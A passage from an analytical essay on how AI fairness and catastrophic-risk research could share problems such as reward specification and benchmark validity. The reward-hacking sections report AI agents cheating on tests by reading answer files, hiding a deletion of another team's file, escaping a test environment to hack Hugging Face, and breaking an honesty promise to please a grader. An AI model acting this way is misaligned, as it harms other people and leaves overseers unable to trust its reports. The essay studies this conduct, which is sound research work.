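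A neat division of labour can hide such differences. In ordinary software development, designers specify what users will see and engineers build it, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of 21 professionals at 14 organisations, found that this arrangement breaks down for AI. For an application that turns emails into a to-do list, for example, the designer has to know what mistakes the model makes, and the engineer has to know what users count as a task to get the training data right.

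Successful teams got round this with what Subramonyam and colleagues call "leaky abstractions", rough sketches and other makeshift materials that show colleagues details a specification would normally hide. They also waited until late in the process to commit to a solution. Both practices complicate Fujimura's view that a clear division of labour makes research more doable, and the advice to give each site in a large project a self-contained part. Dividing the tasks still seems sensible, but fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers who build a test together should probably look at each other's raw examples before they write the scoring rules.

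### Deadlines differ

Lack of time was the highest-rated barrier in Bo and colleagues' survey, at 2.6 out of 4, followed by funding at 2.3. Researchers in every discipline reported a shortage of time, but research with people takes longer because it requires ethics approval, recruiting participants and sometimes weeding out fraudulent ones. One interviewee estimated that a field study might take ten times as long, for a smaller sample. Another knew someone running large human studies who wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work can produce a good result. Companies also update their models so often that the version people tested may be out of use by the time the results appear.

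Fahimi and colleagues found that fixed end dates left too little time for slow work. Their interviewees' projects typically ran for three to five years, and laboratories prioritized whatever they needed to finish on time. User studies came late in the plan, so researchers cut them down or never reached them. One researcher in Greece thought it "quite typical" for a project to end before any real user had tried the software.

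Short schedules also encourage what critics call the "parachute approach", a term *Reciprocal Collaboration* traces to environmental science. Visiting experts tell local people what their problems are, suggest a solution that is too general, and leave. At one company that Deng and colleagues studied, when a designer scheduled a second workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they had not already got the answer last time.

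A sociologist waiting for ethics approval would probably expect to work much more slowly than a catastrophic-risk researcher who finds even a three-month conference review slow. However, none of these studies followed such a pair.

### Why is catastrophic-risk research hard for outsiders to join?

Fahimi and Deng and their colleagues studied people who work on fairness. The closest evidence on catastrophic-risk researchers is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in which Ahmed and colleagues describe how the field recruits, funds and persuades. They imagine an undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the online forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The student gets training, career advice and research through one network.

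Funding has strengthened that network. In 2022 the Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for many of the network's organisations, researchers and media projects. The fund collapsed with FTX, but the community continued, and its members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues did not study fairness research in the same depth, so they can't show whether fairness networks are easier to enter.

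A network like this can spread ideas quickly, but it has trouble rewarding outsiders. On LessWrong, according to *From paperclips to bombs*, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution, and votes from established users count for more. This is a reasonable way to keep out careless posts, but a law professor with twenty years of publications on discrimination would start with no standing there, and her university would be unlikely to promote her for a forum post. A preprint is somewhat better because she can later submit it to a journal, but it may count for little until then.

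A catastrophic-risk researcher who spends months on a paper for FAccT may also find that colleagues who mostly follow the forums never read it. One technical doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that there was "probably some prejudice" in the AI safety community, where people think much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia.

Alignment research seems to have little room for people who check others' results, though this might be a natural first job for an outsider. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence, because one person classified all the papers and a paper can't cite a replication that comes out after it. Even so, a fairness researcher with auditing experience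 could offer the kind of checking these papers lacked, if someone paid for it.

Bo and colleagues argue that funders discourage researchers who study people from applying when they describe their grants in technical terms. Their examples include OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. But one of their interviewees, who reviews grant applications, had seen promising signs that funders were starting to include sociotechnical research.

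## Can reward specification be a shared problem?

A mixed team needs a problem that both communities can study with the methods their own fields accept. Reward specification is a promising candidate because both communities study what goes wrong when developers train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. A proxy can be less accurate for some people than for others, and a capable system can learn to raise its score on the proxy without achieving what the developers want.

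### Cost as a proxy for need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

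The product was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Insurance records don't list need directly, so the manufacturer trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs. This was reasonable because sicker people usually cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The software did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They asked whether the score was calibrated across the two groups, which means that patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race:

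E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

Here *R* is the score, *Y* is the outcome and E is the average. The software came close to passing when the outcome was cost, since at the median score Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. It failed when the outcome was health, since at the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The hospital automatically put patients above that percentile forward for the programme.

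Both results can be true because Black patients received less care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which can make it hard to reach a doctor even with insurance, and to mistrust and discrimination in health care. A more accurate cost prediction would not have helped, because costs understated Black patients' needs. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

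They also trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models predicted:

| Model trained to predict | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but made the algorithm moderately worse at finding the most expensive patients. Doctors, who could consider other patients with fairly high scores, raised that share much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

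The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, so patients with poor access to care may look healthier than they are. But laboratory results such as blood sugar showed the same pattern, so the finding probably does not depend on how the researchers counted illnesses.

The software in this case made fairly accurate predictions and did not game the score. The harm came from the manufacturer's choice of what it should predict.

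### When AI agents game the score

Reward hacking requires a system that can act to raise its own score. Current AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can do this. The security company Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed average cheating rates over 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

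Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files so that programmers don't have to repeat work. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. It is easy to measure free space but harder to tell whether anyone still needs a file. The deletion harmed people who had not given the instruction, a kind of harm that fairness researchers often look for. Gray Swan nevertheless lists reward hacking under catastrophic risks and bias under general risks.

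Cheating rates depend heavily on the task, and telling a model not to cheat only partly works. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files. Instructions against cheating, the strictest of which threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more with an instruction than without one. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

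Constantin (2026) reports similar results from the UK's AI Security Institute in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. All five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Most of this cheating does little damage, but some is serious. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) mentioned the incident in its report on Gray Swan's results.

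The hospital software and the cheating agents have a common structure, which a simple equation shows:

proxy = aim + error

In the hospital, the error was systematically lower for Black patients, so the score understated their needs. This kind of error can do harm even if nobody optimises hard. An agent that searches through many possible actions for the one with the highest score will tend to find actions for which the error is large and positive, and this problem gets worse as the agent gets better at optimising.

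### How a reward model turns judgements into a score

A hospital at least has a record of costs. Developers of chatbots have no comparable number for a good answer, so many of them train a reward model on people's choices. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually works as follows:

1. A model produces two answers, A and B, to the same request.
2. A person, called a rater, chooses the better one.
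3. Developers fit a reward model *r*, which gives every answer a number, to many such choices.
4. They train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before.

The third step needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

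If two answers have the same reward, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 2.2 gives the higher-reward answer a 90% chance. Developers fit *r* to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which they do by minimising the sum of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all comparisons.

The formula has only one *r* for everybody. Suppose someone asks what to do about an ageing parent who can no longer live alone. Answer A recommends a care home, and answer B recommends that the parent move in with the family. In 70% of raters, the probability of choosing A is 0.9, and in the other 30% it is 0.1. The pooled rate is

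0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

For a single pair, the best fit makes σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) equal to this pooled rate, so the reward gap is ln(0.66/0.34), which happens to be about 0.66 as well. Separate fits would give a gap of +2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority. The pooled reward model therefore represents a mild preference for A that nobody in the example has.

The fourth step then makes things much worse for the minority. Under the usual penalty, the best the chatbot can do is give A and B with odds of

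(original odds of A to B) × e^(gap/λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often, the results are:

| Penalty weight λ | How often it gives A | How often it gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With a heavy penalty, the chatbot's answers match the raters' pooled choices. As developers reduce the penalty and optimise harder, the minority's preferred answer almost disappears, even though the raters' views have not changed. A small gap in the reward model can therefore have a large effect on the chatbot's answers.

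The developers might not notice, because a population in which everyone chose A 66% of the time would produce the same pooled rate. They could tell the two apart by asking each rater about the pair twice. If a rater's two choices are independent, raters in the divided population would repeat their answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 55% (0.66² + 0.34²) if everyone had the same mild preference. This works only if someone has recorded which rater made each choice.

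### Can better aggregation help?

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this, most of which draw on work outside machine learning. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as a rater's background or whether the rater had instructions to look for helpful answers or for harmless ones.

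They showed that when every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, ordinary fitting of a reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is its average share of wins against the other answers. The ranking follows this score because, at the best fit, an answer's predicted win rates must have the same total as its actual win rates, so an answer that wins more often overall gets a higher reward.

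Under this rule, adding another answer can change which of the existing answers gets the highest reward. Suppose a third answer, C, recommends hiring a nurse, and 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A. If developers compare only A and B, A wins with 60%. If they also include C, A wins 60% against both B and C, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B now has the highest reward, though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. The developers' choice of which answers to compare has decided the result, and outsiders rarely see that choice. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), showed that near-duplicate answers can distort standard reward models in a similar way, and proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble many others.

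Distributional preference learning estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people may disagree about the answer. Developers can also be cautious and judge each answer by the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this made a reward model less likely to rate a harmful reply to a jailbreak above a safe one. That result should interest both communities, because a method for detecting disagreement among raters also improved resistance to misuse. However, the range does not show who disagrees, and the cautious rule could penalize an answer that the majority dislikes but a minority badly needs.

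In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues address the minority directly by estimating a separate reward model for each group of raters and training the chatbot to do as well as possible for the group with the lowest expected reward. In the example with only A and B, the chatbot would give each answer half the time if developers treated the groups' rewards as equally large. They reported that minority groups' win rates improved by over 33%, with no loss for the majority.

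Someone still has to decide how to compare one group's reward with another's. Comparisons between two answers cannot settle this, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. If 5 were added to every reward in the minority's model, the model would fit the choices equally well, but the minority would look much better off and the training would start to favour the majority. Someone also has to choose the number of groups, and a person who disagrees with most of their own group may be no better off than before.

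These are familiar problems in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, as in voting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that AI developers should use the theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. One co-author is Stuart Russell, whose coffee-fetching robot is a standard example in catastrophic-risk research. Besides choosing between answers, people can give feedback by proposing principles, as members of the public did in Collective Constitutional AI.

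Social choice theory is better at clarifying the options than at picking one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition, which the Borda count breaks, is that the ranking of A and B should not depend on C. Arrow's theorem gives some support to the fairness researchers who doubt that anyone can turn contested values into a single target. But it applies to every voting system, and people still hold elections. Some rules may still be better than others, even though each will have some defect.

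A reward model can also miss how strongly people feel. Suppose satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1. For 60% of users, satisfaction is 0.3 with A and 0 with B. For the other 40%, it is 0 with A and 1 with B. If users usually choose the answer they like better, about 57% of choices will favour A, so a reward model fitted to those choices gives A the higher reward. (This assumes that the probability of choosing A is σ(β × d), where d is satisfaction with A minus satisfaction with B, and β = 10.) Yet average satisfaction is 0.18 with A and 0.4 with B, so the chatbot could have made its users more than twice as satisfied on average by giving them B.

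In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the worst such ratio, with the average taken over all users, a method's distortion. They proved that ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. They also proved that once training includes the penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour, the distortion can be exponentially large or even unlimited, depending on how developers pick the pairs. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a way of answering that no other way would beat on average in direct comparisons. Its distortion is about β/2, and they proved that no method can have a lower worst case. But with two answers and a 57% majority for A, Nash learning would also choose A. To do better, developers would need to ask people how much they care, which gives people a reason to exaggerate.

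All of these methods include a judgement about what a good compromise is. A developer who maximises average satisfaction accepts that some people may do very badly, while one who protects the worst-off group may make most people slightly less satisfied. Mathematicians can work out the consequences of each choice, but they have no special authority to decide between them.

### A fairer score can still be gamed

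Even if everyone agreed on a rule for combining preferences, developers would still be training a system to get a high score, and the system might come to do what scores well even when people want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically whenever the grader, the automated process that scores the outputs, rewards what people want.

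Their method separates the two. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described graders that reward one coding style and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the styles. Neither style was better, so if both copies moved towards the style the grader supposedly rewarded, the grader was influencing the model more than the users were. The documents described only what graders and users preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the models could not simply imitate behaviour they had read about.

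Højmark and colleagues measured the effect as a difference in log-odds:

logit(rate when the grader rewards it) − logit(rate when the grader rewards the opposite)

The logit of *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the formula that converted a pooled rate of 0.66 into a reward gap. The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

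They also tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run with no safety training. In this task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds during training.

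This is fairly strong evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the supposed preferences. It is weaker evidence about the products people use, which do have safety training. The trend also varied between tests. The grader in these experiments was a program that scores code, not a reward model fitted to people's judgements, so the result may not apply to reward models.

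The invented documents described users as one worldwide community of programmers who shared the same preference. The experiment can therefore show whether a model favors its grader over users, but not which users it would favor if users disagreed with each other. Research on aggregation, by contrast, usually studies whose preferences go into the score and assumes that the system will faithfully pursue whatever the score represents.

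Solving one problem would not solve the other. A perfectly fair reward model would not stop an agent from deleting another team's file if doing so raised the agent's score. The chatbot that recommends a care home 99.9% of the time is doing exactly what its training rewards rather than cheating, so making it more obedient would not help the families who wanted the other answer.

Aggregation and gaming probably interact, which complicates the obvious plan of having fairness researchers study aggregation and catastrophic-risk researchers study gaming. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against collaborations that split fairness and alignment in this way without asking how the pieces interact. A minority's reward model rests on fewer comparisons, so it is likely to contain larger errors. MaxMin training pushes hardest to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. The chatbot might then exploit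 those errors, raising the minority's score without making its members any happier with the answers.

A joint team could test this by training a chatbot with increasing amounts of optimisation and asking new raters from each group to judge its answers at each stage. If the minority's score stopped matching its members' judgements at an earlier stage than the majority's did, the team would have found an unequal form of reward hacking. The test requires someone who knows how to measure over-optimisation and someone who knows how to recruit and study the groups, and most of the finding would be lost if the two fields divided the result between them.

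### Whose intention counts?

The two communities also describe the gap between proxy and aim differently. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe responded to the 2016 paper that had turned worries about AI into a technical agenda. They observed that researchers treated safety as preventing accidents in which a system departs from its designer's intent. After examining real incidents, they concluded that the technical vocabulary covers some of what went wrong, but researchers need a broader account of how systems fail in social settings.

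The hospital software illustrates the problem with relying on the designer's intention. If the manufacturer intended to find the sickest patients, the software failed to do so, and the 2016 vocabulary applies. If the manufacturer mainly intended to help hospitals reduce costs, the software did much of what it was supposed to do and still directed help away from Black patients. A patient would have the same complaint in both cases, but a definition based on intention could count only the first as a safety failure.

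A catastrophic-risk researcher could accept this and still defend the narrower question, because whose intentions developers choose matters little if they cannot get a powerful system to follow anyone's. That is a good reason to study control, but a weak reason to postpone choosing whose intentions to follow. Hospitals were using the cost score while researchers were still debating more advanced systems, and developers fit every reward model to somebody's preferences.

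*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) offers a practical way to keep both questions in view. A reward report is a document in which developers record what they are optimising for and why, how the system fits into the organisation that uses it, how they test it, and what they change after release. They update it throughout the system's life because a system can change the people and data around it, so a description written at release goes out of date. Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

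For the hospital software, a reward report would have had to state that the software predicts cost and explain why cost was a good substitute for need. A reader who knew about unequal access to care might have noticed the problem before anyone analysed 50,000 patients' records. A reward report for an AI agent could list known ways of cheating and what developers did after finding each one. The two communities would then read the same kind of document for different reasons. But a report depends on honest and careful authors, and it can't make a company change its objective. The paper's examples show what such reports could contain, but they don't show whether writing them leads to better decisions.

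### Is a reward model a boundary object?

Star's criteria require a boundary object to have a different meaning for each group, meet a specific need in each group's work, exist in both loose and detailed versions, and last at a moderate scale. A reward model easily meets the first. Catastrophic-risk researchers see it as a target that a capable system may learn to exploit, while fairness researchers are more likely to see it as a summary of some people's judgements that leaves out other people's.

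Reward specification does less well on need. If reward models disappeared, much of alignment research would have to change, but most fairness researchers could carry on. Those who study chatbots and preferences need reward models, but someone who audits loan decisions or hospital software does not.

The two fields share a loose idea of a reward model, as a score learned from people's choices, and each could adapt it to its own questions. But AI companies keep many of their reward models private, so outside researchers have little chance to develop a more detailed version. Public reward models help, but they may differ from the ones used to train the most widely used chatbots.

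Reward modelling is well established, but developers replace individual reward models when they train a new chatbot. They also use automatic graders that check code or mathematics without human raters. A joint project built around one reward model could be out of date within a year.

The raters' comparisons are probably a better candidate for a boundary object than the reward model fitted to them. Developers can use the same comparisons to fit a new reward model, fairness researchers can check whose preferences they contain, and catastrophic-risk researchers can use some of them to test whether a chatbot's score still matches people's judgements. This would work only if the data included who made each choice and what instructions they had, much as Grinnell's specimens needed a note of where and when each animal was caught. Researchers would also need the raters' consent and some protection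 for their privacy, because details that reveal a small group's preferences may also identify its members.

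## Can evaluation be a shared problem?

The hospital software predicted costs fairly well, but hospitals read its score as a measure of need. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms fairness researchers study come from mismatches like this, between what people want to measure and what they actually measure. They recommend methods from psychology, education and political science, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence and ideology. Catastrophic-risk researchers who test models for deception could use the same methods, because they can't observe deception directly either.

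### From a concept to a score

Jacobs and Wallach begin with a person's height, which is easy to measure:

measured height = true height + error

If the errors in measuring a person's height are random and centred on zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. Socioeconomic status is harder to measure. A researcher might use income as a stand-in, but this would rank a wealthy artist with a small income far too low. Measuring the artist's income more carefully would not help, because the mistake was to rely on income alone.

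*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from political science. The first level, the background concept, is everything people mean by a word. From this, researchers choose one explicit definition, which must specify what they would observe if the concept were present. They then build an instrument, such as a set of questions with rules for marking the answers, and use it to produce scores.

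Two benchmarks show how this works for stereotyping and for deception. BBQ, a widely used bias test, contains questions that leave out the information needed to answer them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype.

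*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of honesty that compares a model's answers to the same question in two situations. The researchers first make a request that gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Then they ask about the same fact neutrally, several times, to check that the answer is stable. They treat a stable answer as the model's belief, and count the model's statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

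| Level | Stereotyping | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Any fixed idea about a group, whether hostile, flattering or statistically true | Lies, omissions, half-truths, bluffing, playing a part |
| Stated definition | Drawing a conclusion about a person from their group when the text gives no grounds for it | Stating something that contradicts one's own belief so that someone else will accept it |
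| Instrument | BBQ's unanswerable questions | MASK's neutral and pressured requests |
| Score | Share of questions answered correctly | Share of examples that contain a lie |

The stereotyping definition is one reasonable reading of what BBQ's questions test. The choice of definition matters a lot because every definition leaves something out. For example, MASK does not count omissions or evasive answers as lies, so a model that changed the subject whenever the truth was awkward would do well on it.

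Some researchers skip the definition and go almost straight from a general idea to a test. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular stereotyping benchmarks. Their designers left crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Deception research has a similar gap. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily play roles, and that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is deceiving anyone.

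Without a stated definition, people can argue about numbers when they really disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach's main example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Suppose it scores 100 defendants from each of two groups. It labels 50 people in the first group high-risk, and police later rearrest 35 of them. It labels 20 people in the second group high-risk, and police later rearrest 14. The label was therefore right 70% of the time in both groups. But suppose police rearrested 50 people in total from the first group and 20 from the second. The software then wrongly labelled 15 of the 50 people in the first group who were not rearrested (30%), but only 6 of the 80 in the second (7.5%).

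The company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be rearrested, defended it by showing that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. Its critics pointed out that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had more often been rated high risk. When the groups' rearrest rates differ, a system like COMPAS cannot give equal results on both measures. Choosing between them means deciding what fairness requires, and Jacobs and Wallach object that putting the choice in mathematical terms hides it from the people it affects most.

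### Checking whether a test works

A test is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who got 6 out of 100 from a scoring system one year and 96 the next. His teaching had probably not changed that much, so the score was unreliable. Chatbots can give different answers to the same request, so a tester who asks each question only once may also get an unreliable score.

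A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds, and the examples below apply each kind to both concepts.

| Validity | General question | Stereotyping test | Deception test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Does a model that often insults a group score badly? | Does a model with a record of lying score badly? |
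| Content | Does the test cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Does it cover age and disability as well as race? | Does it cover omissions as well as false statements? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other good tests of the same concept? | Do two bias tests rank models alike? | Do two honesty tests rank models alike? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from those for other concepts? | Does the score just follow reasoning ability? | Does it just follow factual knowledge? |
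| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts outside the test? | Do members of the group report more bad answers? | Does the model mislead its users? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what researchers have good reason to expect? | Does training on prejudiced text make the score worse? | Does a reward for lying make it worse? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Do developers neglect groups the test leaves out? | Do developers train models to pass the test? |

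Tests can also agree with one another and all be wrong. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably match those of other tools that rely on arrests, even though police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes.

The deception test, MASK, has fairly good discriminant validity, because it measures something other than knowledge. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more of the facts in the test (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest about them (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the results support the method but can't show how honest current models are.

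### How good are current tests?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks. It covers 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined the concept it measured, chose its questions, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

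About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, since they tend to measure things like "harmlessness". At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on data chosen because it was easy to get, which can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam designed for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles harder numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and just over half offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

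The review has its own weaknesses. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out the private tests AI companies use before a release. But even if the percentages are off by several points, validity was clearly not a routine part of benchmark design.

Catastrophic-risk researchers had already found a more specific problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, several of whom later worked on MASK, asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. They combined a set of ordinary capability tests into one score per model, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then checked how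 closely each safety test ranked the models in the same order:

| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, unanswerable questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
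| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A higher score means safer behaviour on every test, so the negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. For comparison, scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics exams, which are meant to measure nearly the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. A company could improve its results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by building a more capable model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

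The bias tests in the study mostly had low correlations with capability, but this does not show that fairness researchers' methods are better, because random scores would also have low correlations. A test with a high correlation can still be useful, since a more capable model may really be less likely to cause accidents.

In a 2026 study, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks whose results were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Among bias tests, and among tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests, many correlations were close to zero or negative. This might mean that the tests are bad, or that "bias" covers several different things.

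BBQ's accuracy score followed reasoning tests more closely than it followed other bias tests. When a question has no answer, a model might still pick one because it is prejudiced or because it failed to notice that there was none. Ren and colleagues had similarly found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and scores on BBQ's answerable questions. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so some of those releases may contain little evidence about bias.

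Another fairness test has almost the opposite defect. The model uses facts such as race, gender and education to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and it scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned about real income gaps may therefore look more biased than one that hasn't. Whether it should again depends on how bias is defined, because an accurate prediction can still be an unjust basis for a decision.

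In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. So if one team measures bias with multiple-choice questions and another measures deception by having a model grade long answers, some of the difference between their results will come from the difference in format.

### What does each side's testing miss?

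Catastrophic-risk researchers have been good at finding alarming behaviour but less careful about interpreting it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers do not share) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers loved their animals and collected impressive anecdotes. Then one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

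Summerfield and colleagues saw similar problems in scheming research, including a shortage of control conditions. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then observed it working against oversight. This shows that the model can work against oversight, but it is weaker evidence that the model tends to do so without such encouragement. Summerfield and colleagues criticized the methods but consider the risk itself serious.

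Some later work has better controls. The 2026 study of cheating on cybersecurity tasks compared the same models with and without an instruction not to cheat. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models across 28 professional scenarios in paired conditions, one neutral and one with inducements to deceive. Inducements increased deception in every model, and some models that were relatively honest in neutral conditions became more deceptive than their rivals. A ranking from only one condition could therefore lead a buyer to choose the wrong model.

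Fairness researchers' tests have a different weakness. Many estimate how a model treats groups on average over a fixed set of questions, which says little about rare events or about users who are trying to cause harm. Suppose a model gives usable help with a weapon once in every 100,000 requests for it. A test with 1,000 such requests would have only about a 1% chance of seeing this happen even once:

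1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

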